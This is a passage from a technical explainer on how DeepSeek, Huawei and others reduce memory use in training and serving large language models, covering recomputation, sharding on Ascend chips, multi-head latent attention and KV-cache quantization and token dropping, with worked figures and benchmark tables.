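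The next table applies the formula to a conventional transformer with DeepSeek-V3's main dimensions: 61 layers, a width of 7,168, 128 attention heads and passages of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V3's actual layers differ, so the figures show the scale of the problem rather than the model's real memory use. The overheads are those Korthikanti and colleagues reported for their own models.

| Method | Activations for one passage | Cost |
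|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 716 GB | none |
| Selective recomputation | 61 GB | 1.6–2.7% more arithmetic |
| Full recomputation | 3.6 GB, plus working space for one layer | 30–40% more time |

Full recomputation adds about a third more work because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass turns three units of work into four. The lower figure for selective recomputation comes from GPT-3 and MT-NLG, older models that were much wider than DeepSeek-V3 and trained on passages half as long. The added work rises with passage length relative to width, so it would be higher in this example, though still under 10 percent. Selective recomputation reduced activation memory by 70 percent for GPT-3 and 65 percent for MT-NLG.

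Korthikanti and colleagues also divided the remaining activations among the chips that shared a layer. On models with 530 billion and 1 trillion weights, the combination cut the time overhead per layer from 36 percent with full recomputation to 2 percent. They then ran the 530-billion-weight model on 2,240 NVIDIA A100s and measured model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' rated computing speed used for calculations the model strictly needs, not counting repeats. Utilization rose from 42.1 percent with full recomputation to 54.2 percent with the combination.

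Many current systems use FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small blocks and never writes the full table of scores to HBM, so the second term of the formula mostly disappears. Engineers now choose which of the remaining activations to recalculate, often deciding separately for each operation.

### How DeepSeek trains with less memory

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and divided the model among them in three ways, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It split the layers into 16 groups, each on a different set of chips, and passed batches of text through the groups in sequence. It spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips. It then used ZeRO stage 1 to shard the optimizer data across the chips that still held copies of the same weights.

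The experts account for about 97 percent of the weights, so the first two splits provide most of the reduction in weight memory. At 2 bytes per weight, they leave about 3.4 GB of weights on each chip, compared with 1,342 GB under ZeRO stage 1 alone. DeepSeek could therefore avoid the heavier traffic of ZeRO stage 3.

DeepSeek then used some of this memory to speed up training. Its pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds text in from both ends of the pipeline so that chips can calculate while they exchange data. This requires two copies of the weights, which brings the total to about 7 GB per chip. The benefit is large because sending tokens to experts in other servers takes about as long as the arithmetic.

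Splitting a model's layers across a pipeline of chip groups doesn't reduce the memory the first group needs for activations. To keep every group busy, the first group has to start new batches before earlier ones return for their backward pass. With 16 groups, it holds activations from up to 16 batches at once, which cancels out the saving from having only a sixteenth of the layers.

V3's engineers therefore also used selective recomputation. The chips keep MLA's compressed vectors and expand them into full keys and values again during the backward pass. They also recalculate the normalization steps, which rescale the numbers between operations, and the output of the experts' activation function. The report describes the overhead of recomputing the keys, values and normalization steps as minor but gives no figure. Storing many of the remaining activations in 1 byte instead of 2 saves additional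 memory.

DeepSeek also stored Adam's two running averages at 2 bytes each instead of 4 and saw no loss of quality. That cut the optimizer data from 12 bytes per weight to 8. But DeepSeek kept gradients at 4 bytes instead of the usual 2, so the net saving was 2 bytes per weight. In the example, this reduces memory from 10.7 TB to about 9.4 TB, which is useful but small compared with the saving from dividing the model.

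V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights and would need 25.6 TB of memory in the standard setup. DeepSeek trained most of it with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per weight instead of two. DeepSeek chose Muon for faster and more stable training, but it also saves memory. If the average takes 4 bytes, the total falls to 12 bytes per weight, or 19.2 TB.

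Muon is harder to combine with ZeRO than Adam is. Adam updates each weight separately, so ZeRO can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the gradient for a whole matrix at once. DeepSeek therefore assigns complete matrices to chips and balances the load as evenly as it can. For weights outside the experts, chips with less to store add padding to match the fullest one, which typically wastes less than 10 percent of the memory involved. The experts consist of many small matrices, which are easy to distribute and need very little padding.

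V4 also has wider connections between layers, which carry four times as many numbers and increase activation memory. DeepSeek recalculates most of these numbers instead of storing them. Even after this and other optimizations, the wider connections add 6.7 percent to the time of a pipeline stage. DeepSeek built a tool to make it easier to choose what to recompute. Engineers mark individual results, and the tool finds the smallest set of calculations needed to recover them.

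### What Huawei reports

Huawei has described similar methods for its own chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the company's Pangu Team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team used a 16-stage pipeline, split each layer's main matrices across eight chips and spread the experts over groups of chips.

The team found that memory limits restricted how it could arrange the model, and that recalculating entire layers cost too much time. It chose three targets instead:

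- the keys and values in attention;
- the copies of tokens that the system makes when it sorts them by expert, which took up more activation memory than anything else;
- the experts' activation function, which saved the most memory for the time it cost.

The team also moved some results that took a lot of computation to recalculate into the servers' ordinary memory until the backward pass needed them. Together, these more selective ways of saving memory made training faster, raising utilization by 15.8 percent relative to the starting point. Other improvements, mainly to communication and software overhead, brought the total gain to 58.7 percent and utilization to 30.0 percent.

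*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that a smaller Huawei model trained stably without fine-grained recomputation or moving data to ordinary memory, because the model and its pipeline were small enough for the activations to fit.

In Huawei's tests, Pangu Ultra MoE scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. If Huawei's account is accurate, Ascend chips could train a model of this size by 2025. The reported speed was a modest 1.46 million tokens a second, at which training on the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 117 days.

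### The June 2026 run on Ascend chips

In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutions announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to a Shenzhen government post cited by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights, whereas less resource-intensive methods train only a small set of added weights.

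According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), the project took a month and ran for more than 1,500 steps of about 27 seconds each, with utilization of 34.9 percent. The team split the weights, gradients, activations and optimizer data across the cluster. It also wrote 3,000 examples to improve how the model turns practical problems into mathematics, and one benchmark score rose by more than 5 points.

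The run is good evidence that sharding works on Chinese hardware at this scale. At 16 bytes per weight, the model needs 25.6 TB, or about 26 GB per chip when sharded across 1,000 chips. A 910C has 128 GB, which leaves about 100 GB for activations and working space.

It is much less informative about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, because the team started with a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained. Some coverage blurred the difference between pretraining and later training. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) reports in its title that Chinese chips "successfully trained" a trillion-parameter model, and concludes that they can now handle training for top models.

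The amounts of work also differ greatly. At 27 seconds each, 1,500 steps take about 11 hours. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which requires at least about 350,000 steps. Pretraining on Ascend would also need many more chips to finish in a reasonable time, and those chips would have to keep working together for months despite hardware failures. Pangu Ultra MoE is more relevant evidence of whether Ascend can do this, although it comes from the company selling the chips.

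### Plans for DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek may soon provide a stronger test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that the company planned to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips. Until now, DeepSeek has mainly used Ascend to run finished models. The Chinese text carried by 东方财富网, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), explicitly mentions pretraining.

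Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 series would be the main hardware for training DeepSeek V5. Reports of the plan rely on unnamed industry sources, and Radar Digital (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* that it has not been officially confirmed.

At the end of September, DeepSeek released versions of several of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere, and that Huawei needs a leading laboratory to show what its chips can do.

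Larger models could use up much of the memory saved. The Information has reported that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion weights and plans to reach 8 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026). In the standard setup, 8 trillion weights would need 128 TB, not counting activations, which is all the memory of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

### What the savings cost in chips

Sharding reduces the memory needed on each chip, but the cluster still has to hold one complete copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer states, so small clusters benefit less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB per chip on eight chips, even with all three sharded. That is more than an H800 or an Ascend 910C can hold.

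Large clusters already have plenty of memory in total. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had 164 TB, about fifteen times what the standard setup needs for V3's weights, gradients and optimizer data. DeepSeek needed that many chips for their computing power, so halving the memory per weight would not have let it train the model on half as many chips in the same time.

A country short of HBM could also benefit by building training chips with less HBM on each. Outside reinforcement learning, training tolerates slower memory better than decode does. Huawei's Pangu Team likewise found in simulations that arithmetic usually limits training while memory access limits inference.

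How much HBM this would save depends on how much recomputation slows training. Suppose Huawei built a version of the Ascend 910C with six HBM stacks instead of eight, and a laboratory needed full recomputation to fit its model in memory. If training took 36 percent longer, the laboratory would need 36 percent more chips to finish on time. It would then use 8.2 stacks for every eight it used before, so it would save no HBM. With five stacks per chip and the same slowdown, it would use 6.8, a saving of 15 percent.

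Selective recomputation makes the trade much better. If it added only 2 percent to training time, a version of the chip with six stacks would use 6.1 stacks for every eight used by the original, saving almost a quarter. Both calculations assume that the lower bandwidth doesn't slow training, which becomes less likely with each stack removed. The additional chips would also need more processors, and China has trouble making enough of those too.

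## How does multi-head latent attention shrink the KV cache?

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token in each layer and derives every head's key and value from it. This makes DeepSeek-V3's cache 57 times smaller than it would be with full attention. MLA also increases the arithmetic needed for decoding, which matters little on some of the chips NVIDIA has sold to China but a great deal on others.

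### From full attention to a shared vector

In full multi-head attention, every head stores its own key and value for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. With full attention, it would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, or about 4.0 MB per token across all layers at 2 bytes per number. The cache for a single 128,000-token conversation would fill the memory of more than six H800s.

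*TransMLA* (2025) treats the number of groups in grouped-query attention (GQA) as adjustable. GQA is the same as full attention when there are as many groups as heads, and becomes multi-query attention (MQA), in which all heads share one key and one value per token, when there is only one group. Using fewer groups saves memory, but sharing a key makes it harder for heads to pick out different information from the same token. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, describe quality as falling when each group contains more heads.

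MLA gives each of the 128 heads its own keys and values, but calculates them all from the same 512 stored numbers. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position. The table applies each design to DeepSeek-V3's dimensions.

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| GQA with eight groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
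| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| MQA | 256 | 31 KB | 4 GB |

GQA would have to use about two groups to match the size of MLA's cache. Among released models, Zhao and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use GQA. MLA's cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Singh points out, so a million tokens would take 70 GB.

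### The equations

Each layer receives a list of 7,168 numbers, *h*, for every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the layer then calculates:

1. **c = D × h**, the latent vector. The matrix *D* projects the 7,168 numbers down to 512.
2. **r = rotate(P × h)**, a position key of 64 numbers that all heads share.
3. **kᵢ = (Aᵢ × c, r)**, the key for head *i*. The matrix *Aᵢ* projects the latent vector up to 128 numbers, and adding *r* makes 192.
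4. **vᵢ = Bᵢ × c**, the value for head *i*, with 128 numbers.

The cache holds only *c* and *r*. The differences between heads are now in the matrices *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ*, which are part of the model's weights, so the chip stores them once instead of once per token. Training adjusts all of these matrices together, so the model can learn to fit the information the heads use into the 512 numbers.

(DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its queries, to 1,536 numbers. This saves activation memory during training but has no effect on the cache, since the model doesn't store old queries.)

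The rotation in step 2 encodes each token's position, which attention does not otherwise account for. Most models rotate the numbers in each query and key by angles that depend on that position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

### Decoding from the latent vector

The chip could rebuild all the keys and values from the latent vectors at every decode step. But that would take about 34 million operations for each cached token in each layer, which would be hopeless for a long text. Rearranging the matrix products avoids it:

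**qᵢ · (Aᵢ × c) = (Aᵢᵀ × qᵢ) · c**

Here *qᵢ* is the part of head *i*'s query that doesn't depend on position, and *Aᵢᵀ* is *Aᵢ* with its rows and columns swapped. On the left, the chip has to expand every cached *c* into a key. On the right, it converts the query into 512 numbers once and compares the result directly with each *c*. Adding the position part, *pᵢ*, gives the full attention score for a cached token:

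**score = ((Aᵢᵀ × qᵢ) · c + pᵢ · r) / √192**

The values work the same way. If *wₛ* is the share of attention that token *s* receives, then:

**Σ wₛ × (Bᵢ × cₛ) = Bᵢ × Σ (wₛ × cₛ)**

The chip can therefore add up the latent vectors first and expand only the total. Both rearrangements give the same answer as full expansion, apart from rounding. Converting the query and expanding the total together take about 34 million operations per layer, as many as expanding a single cached token. The chip does this once per step instead of once for every cached token.

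The rearrangement also explains why MLA needs a separate position key. If the model rotated the expanded keys, each cached token would have a different rotation between the query and *Aᵢ*, so no single converted query would work for all of them. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on compressing the cache further, gives this as the reason for keeping the position key separate.

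Expanding the keys and values makes more sense during training and prefill, when many queries can use them. Each comparison also takes less compute, because the expanded keys and values are much shorter than the latent vector. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model uses the expanded form for training and prefill and the latent form for decode.

Another choice is whether to multiply the query's projection matrix and *Aᵢᵀ* together in advance. This saves arithmetic, but with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions the product holds three times as many numbers as the two matrices it replaces, and the chip has to read them all. In *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, Geens and Verhelst (2025) simulated both options for a single user and found that recalculating the product was faster on most hardware. Preparing it in advance was faster only on chips with little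 arithmetic power relative to their bandwidth.

### What the compression does to quality

DeepSeek originally based its case for MLA on its own tests from 2024. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that MQA and GQA performed worse than full attention in those tests, while MLA performed better than full attention with a far smaller cache. By the time of DeepSeek-V3, the company described MLA more cautiously, as comparable to full attention.

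Later tests support the more cautious claim. Zadouri and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 183 million to 1.47 billion weights, and measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 10, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. MLA beat full attention at every size, but its lead over GQA with four groups disappeared as the models grew. At 433 million weights, perplexity was 12.56 for MLA and 12.92 for GQA. At 1.47 billion, it was 10.26 for MLA and 10.20 for GQA, and GQA was also slightly ahead on a set of benchmarks, at 60.2 percent against 59.1.

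GQA also had lower perplexity than full attention at all four sizes, which doesn't fit DeepSeek's earlier ranking. But these models were very small. On MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, the 433-million-parameter and 876-million-parameter models all scored around 25 percent, no better than guessing. If sharing keys mainly hurts a model on harder questions, this experiment would not have shown it.

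*GLM-5* (2026), from a much larger project by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that MLA did worse than eight-group GQA when trained with Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek also used for V4. MLA scored 48.9 on a set of difficult reasoning problems, while GQA scored 53.3. The team traced the problem to how Muon updates MLA's large projection matrices. Splitting the matrices by head, so that each head could change at its own rate, raised the score to 51.8.

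This fix closed a bit more than half the gap between MLA and GQA. Across the four benchmarks the GLM-5 team reports, GQA averages 54.8, the original MLA 51.6 and the corrected version 53.4, so the team's claim that the fix made MLA match GQA seems a little generous. The team still kept MLA for a model with 744 billion weights, which suggests that it considered the smaller cache worth the remaining loss.

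Developers can also convert existing models to MLA. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) reports that converting Llama2-7B, an older Meta model, with further training on 6 billion tokens, cut its cache by 87.5 percent and lowered its average benchmark score from 60.2 to 59.0. Scores fell more for smaller models. In one set of twelve speed tests in *MLAfication* (2026), replacing GQA with a 512-number latent vector raised output by 3 to 55 percent.

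The evidence therefore favours MLA over full attention fairly clearly, since MLA performs at least about as well with a far smaller cache. Compared with GQA, MLA's cache is 3.6 times smaller, but its quality is either the same or slightly lower, depending on how well the training is set up.

### The price in arithmetic

MLA reads less data by doing more arithmetic with each number it reads. With GQA, a head's query and the cached key and value are each 128 numbers long. When MLA decodes from the latent vector, each head compares 576 numbers and then adds up 512. Each number takes one multiplication and one addition, so MLA performs 2 × (576 + 512) = 2,176 operations per head for every cached token, compared with 2 × (128 + 128) = 512 for GQA. This is 4.25 times as many, the same ratio that Ni and colleagues give.

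All 128 heads use the same 1,152 bytes, so the arithmetic intensity of MLA is:

**128 × 2,176 / 1,152 ≈ 242 operations per byte**

Full attention manages about 1 and eight-group GQA 16, and batching more users doesn't raise any of these figures.

The H800's ridge point is about 295 operations per byte, so an intensity of 242 uses both its arithmetic and its bandwidth almost fully. The H20 has weaker arithmetic and faster memory, so its ridge point is only 37. The H20-3e, a version with 141 GB of even faster memory, has a ridge point of 31. The next table shows the theoretical time one layer needs to attend to 8,192 cached tokens for one user, based on the chip specifications in *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026).

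| Chip | Design | Reading the cache | Arithmetic | Longer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | MLA | 2.8 µs | 2.3 µs | 2.8 µs |
| H800 | GQA with eight groups | 10.0 µs | 0.5 µs | 10.0 µs |
| H20-3e | MLA | 2.0 µs | 15.4 µs | 15.4 µs |
| H20-3e | GQA with eight groups | 7.0 µs | 3.6 µs | 7.0 µs |

On the H800, MLA is about 3.6 times as fast as GQA. On the H20-3e, MLA takes more than twice as long as GQA even though it reads far less data, and the memory would be idle almost 90 percent of the time.

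*GLM-5* describes DeepSeek's choice of 128 heads as fitted to the H800 and unsuitable for other hardware. The GLM-5 team used a third fewer heads and made each one wider, which reduces the arithmetic in decode by a third and leaves the cache unchanged. In the team's tests, this version scored about as well as the one with more heads. The team also adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, so it had good reason not to design for the H800 alone.

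*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, estimates the effect on cost. With 8,000 tokens of context and 8-bit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, a GQA model, reads 2.7 times as much cache per token as DeepSeek-V3 but does only a sixth as much attention arithmetic. StepFun calculates that the H800 is the cheapest chip for DeepSeek-V3 and the H20 the cheapest for Qwen3. Its own model, Step-3, has a slightly smaller cache than DeepSeek-V3 and needs less than a quarter of the attention arithmetic. StepFun has an interest in this comparison, but the comparison shows that a small cache doesn't have to require as much arithmetic as MLA does.

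Methods that generate several tokens per step add to the problem. DeepSeek-V3 supports multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts one or more extra tokens and then checks them all in a single pass over the cache. With one extra token, MLA's intensity doubles to 484, which is too high even for an H800. Meng and Pan calculate that the H800 would then process only 1.22 times as many tokens per second through attention, instead of twice as many. An H20-3e would gain nothing, since arithmetic already limits it.

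### Copies of the cache on every chip

The figures so far are for a single chip. Large models run on many chips, and operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among the chips. With eight chips, each handles 16 of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads. Under GQA with eight groups, each chip needs only the keys and values of its own group, so the cache can be split evenly across the eight chips, but under MLA every head needs the whole latent vector, so every chip has to keep a complete copy.

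On eight chips, MLA's eight copies of its 70 KB cache take 562 KB per token, more than twice the 250 KB that eight-group GQA needs in total. On four chips, MLA's four copies take 281 KB, still slightly more than GQA. Zadouri and colleagues likewise find that the two designs use about the same memory per chip with a four-way split.

Operators can avoid most of the copying with data parallelism, in which different chips handle different users. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes decode units of 320 H800s, each divided into 80 groups of four chips. The experts are spread over all 320 chips, but each group handles the attention work for its own users, so each user's cache is stored on four chips instead of 320.

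This works well for a company with many users but less well for a small operator, because some chips sit idle when there are few requests, and one very long conversation can delay the rest. Zadouri and colleagues tested an alternative that divides the latent vector into parts, each serving its own group of heads, so that chips can hold different parts. On eight H100s with 64 requests at once, it produced up to twice as many tokens per second as MLA. With a mixture of long and short texts, it was about 2.5 times as fast as MLA with data parallelism. In their 1.47-billion-weight models, a version with two parts scored 60.0 percent on benchmarks, compared with 59.1 percent for MLA.

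### GQLA: one model, two ways to decode

Meng and Pan, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, wanted a model that could run efficiently on both kinds of chip. Switching ordinary MLA to a GQA-style cache on an H20 would bring back the full 4.0 MB per token, because its 128 heads all have different keys and values. In group-query latent attention (GQLA), heads in the same group share the matrices that expand the latent vector, so with eight groups the expanded form has only eight keys and eight values per token.

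The same weights then support two ways of decoding:

- The latent path stores 576 numbers per token and layer, exactly as in MLA, and suits chips with plenty of arithmetic power.
- The expanded path stores the eight keys and values. It needs 5,120 bytes per token and layer instead of 1,152, partly because existing GQA software stores a copy of the position key for each group, but it does far less arithmetic.

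Single-chip tests of the attention calculation agree with the theory. The latent path was 3.5 times as fast as the expanded path on an H800, while the expanded path was 2.1 times as fast as the latent path on an H20-3e.

Meng and Pan then converted DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and ran it on eight H20-3e chips using tensor parallelism. They tested both paths on the same requests, with the same number of users in each batch and 512-token answers.

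| Prompt length | Users in the batch | Latent path | Expanded path | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 64 | 330 tokens/s | 405 tokens/s | 23% |
| 16K tokens | 40 | 143 tokens/s | 193 tokens/s | 35% |
| 32K tokens | 20 | 62 tokens/s | 81 tokens/s | 31% |
| 64K tokens | 10 | 24 tokens/s | 29 tokens/s | 22% |

It would be easy to take these gains of 22 to 35 percent as the cost of MLA's extra arithmetic, but copying explains them better. When eight chips split the heads, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but still reads a full copy of the latent vectors, so the intensity drops from 242 to about 30, just below the H20-3e's ridge point. Bandwidth limits both paths at that point. The expanded path reads less because its 5,120 bytes split into 640 per chip, compared with 1,152 for the latent path. (With a four-way split it would still be the larger of the two, at 1,280 bytes; the break-even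 point is about 4.4 chips.)

The smaller cache per chip also left room for more users. With 16K prompts, the expanded path could serve 72 users in the memory the latent path needed for 40, and it produced 215 tokens a second, 50 percent more than the latent path.

These results are limited as evidence about MLA in practice for two reasons. Meng and Pan compared the expanded path with fully copied latent vectors, and did not test data parallelism, which DeepSeek uses to reduce the copying. The two paths also ran on different software, and some of the speed difference comes from how well each program was written. For one chip's share of an eight-way split, counting only the attention calculation, the expanded path should in theory be 1.8 times as fast on an H20-3e, but the measured figure was 7.8 times.

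The conversion's effect on quality is also uncertain. The converted model averaged 77.79 percent on eight benchmarks, almost the same as the original's 77.84, but its perplexity rose from 3.21 to 6.05. These benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and a model can still pick the right answer when its predictions have become much less certain. A long answer takes thousands of predictions in a row, so the rise in perplexity is a reason to doubt that the converted model would write or reason as well as the original.

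Further training might repair the damage. A smaller MLA model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 71.8 percent to 68.2 percent after conversion, then recovered to 71.6 percent after training on 12 billion tokens. Meng and Pan did not retrain the converted DeepSeek model. They also trained GQLA models from scratch and found that the gap in training loss between GQLA and MLA shrank to 0.004 at the largest size. But those models had eight heads in each group, while the converted DeepSeek model has sixteen and is therefore compressed more.

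### Which restricted chips gain most

MLA helps most on chips with a lot of arithmetic power relative to their memory bandwidth, such as the H800. To meet earlier export rules, NVIDIA slowed the links between H800s but left their arithmetic and memory as fast as the H100's. The H20 was designed for rules that limited arithmetic, so it has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic power. MLA still lets the H20 hold about 3.6 times as many tokens as eight-group GQA if the operator avoids duplicating the cache, but it can make decode slower. Ascend chips fall between the two, and *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives a ridge point of 175 for the 910B.

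An HBM shortage pushes chips towards the H800's end of the range, because removing stacks reduces bandwidth but not computing power. An H800 with only two of its five stacks would take 7.0 microseconds per layer to read an 8,192-token MLA cache, compared with 10.0 microseconds for a complete H800 using eight-group GQA. For cache reads, MLA can therefore more than make up for the loss of three stacks.

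Multi-head latent attention shrinks only the KV cache, so the chip would still read the model's weights at two-fifths of the speed and have only 32 GB to store them. An operator would have to spread the model over more chips, and if that meant splitting the attention heads further, each additional chip would need its own copy of the cache. A large service like DeepSeek's keeps the saving because it has enough users to give each small group of chips its own share of them.

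## How far can the KV cache be compressed beyond that, and at what cost in quality?

DeepSeek has compressed the cache far beyond what MLA achieved. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 KB per token, while V4.1-Flash, deployed in September 2026, stores 890 bytes, about 1/79 as much. The company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports little loss of quality. The evidence is fairly strong for programming and reasoning but weaker for finding small details in very long texts. Some cruder compression methods fail badly.

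### What each method saves

Some methods for shrinking the KV cache reduce the memory it takes up, some reduce the data the chip reads at each decode step, and some do both.

| Method | Saves capacity | Saves bandwidth | Can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fewer bits per number | yes | yes | yes |
| Dropping tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading only selected tokens | no | yes | yes |
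| Merging neighbouring tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Sharing a cache between layers | yes | not by itself | yes |
| Paging | yes | no | no |
| Sharing prefixes | yes | usually no | no |

Layers that share a cache store it only once, but each layer still has to read it from HBM, because the processor's own memory is too small to hold a long cache from one layer to the next.

Paging and prefix sharing are the safest methods because they do not change the stored numbers. Older serving software reserved a long stretch of memory for every request and left 60 to 80 percent of the cache space unused, according to Singh. Paging allocates space in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as the text grows, which cuts the waste to under 4 percent. Prefix sharing keeps one copy of opening text that several requests share. If eight requests to Llama-3-70B share 96,000 tokens and each adds 32,000 of its own,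 their caches take 115 GB instead of 336 GB. Paging is already standard in serving software, so a laboratory short of HBM probably already has most of that saving.

### Fewer bits per number

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values, so the system divides the cache into small groups of numbers and stores a scale for each group. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share a scale, and the possible sizes before scaling are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest number in a group sets the scale, so one unusually large number can cause smaller ones to be rounded to 0. If the largest is 6, the scale is 1 and a 2 is stored exactly. If the largest is 60, the scale is 10, the smallest size above zero becomes 5, and the 2 is rounded to 0.

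Ni and colleagues tested how lower precision affects two large Chinese models that use MLA, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3. They ran nine benchmarks with the cache and the attention calculation at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, the average score fell by only 0.06 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for Kimi-K3. The table shows some of the 4-bit results for direct rounding and for a corrected version. SciCode and LiveCodeBench test programming, AIME tests competition mathematics, and RULER and MRCR test retrieval from texts of 128,000 tokens.

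| Benchmark | R1, 16-bit | R1, direct 4-bit | R1, corrected | K3, 16-bit | K3, direct 4-bit | K3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 42.6 | 40.6 | 43.1 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 58.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.3 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 57.5 | 10.7 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.1 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 96.2 |
| RULER | 93.0 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| MRCR | 36.4 | 29.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
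| Average of all nine | 59.8 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 80.3 |

Direct rounding almost destroyed Kimi-K3's ability to program but lowered its RULER score by only 1 point. Testing the compressed model with RULER alone would have missed the damage. Small errors may matter more when a model writes thousands of tokens that build on one another than when it only looks up a fact.

Most of the error came from the 64 numbers that MLA stores separately for each token, which in DeepSeek's models encode the token's position. Their peaks were 3.9 to 125 times as large as those of the other 512 numbers. The corrected version also stores the rounding error of these 64 numbers, again in 4 bits, which takes up a tenth of the finished cache. For DeepSeek-R1, the whole cache comes to 22 KB per token, 3.2 times smaller than at 16 bits.

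The evidence on compression below 4 bits is older. Singh collects results from papers published in 2023 and 2024. The 3-bit method KVQuant raised perplexity by less than 0.1, and the 2-bit method KIVI raised it by 0.03 to 0.3. Both group values carefully to contain the outliers, whereas plain 2-bit rounding raises perplexity by more than one point. Most of these results come from tests of short predictions, so given what happened to Kimi-K3, they are weak evidence of whether a modern reasoning model would maintain its quality at 2 bits.

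Storing the cache in fewer bits also doesn't always make decoding faster. If the chip has to convert the numbers back to 8 bits before using them, the arithmetic takes as long as before. Ni and colleagues avoid this by also doing the arithmetic in 4 bits, which NVIDIA's newest chips support but the H20 and H800 do not. On an H20, where arithmetic already limits the speed of MLA, a 4-bit cache would make room for more users but not speed up attention.

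The extra room can still save a lot of time. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded programming sessions, 48 at a time, on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-R1 with the same amount of cache memory. The 4-bit version could reuse 87 percent of its input from the cache, compared with 77 percent for the 8-bit version, which had to delete and recalculate more. The wait for a first token, measured at the slowest tenth of requests, was 31 seconds with the 4-bit version, down from 108 with the 8-bit version.

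### Dropping tokens

Most earlier tokens receive very little attention, so a system can delete some of them and keep the rest. The methods differ in how they choose:

- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones.
- H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far.
- SnapKV keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most.

The losses look small on broad collections of long-text tasks. Singh cites reports that H2O kept 97 to 99 percent of the original performance with half the tokens, and that SnapKV kept 96 to 98 percent with a quarter of them.

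Retrieval tasks can fail abruptly rather than gradually. If a user asks for a code number that appears once in the middle of a book, the model can answer if the system has kept those tokens, but no later step can recover them once they are deleted. StreamingLLM always deletes them once the text is long enough. SnapKV does better when the question comes at the end of the prompt, but it may already have deleted the tokens needed for a second question about a different passage.

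Average scores hide this because many questions about a long document don't depend on one exact passage. Singh advises operators to keep at least half the tokens unless a retrieval test shows that fewer are enough, and to delete none when the work depends on retrieval. DeepSeek's recent models keep some record of the whole text instead of deleting tokens, and save bandwidth by reading only part of that record.

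### V3.2: reading only selected tokens

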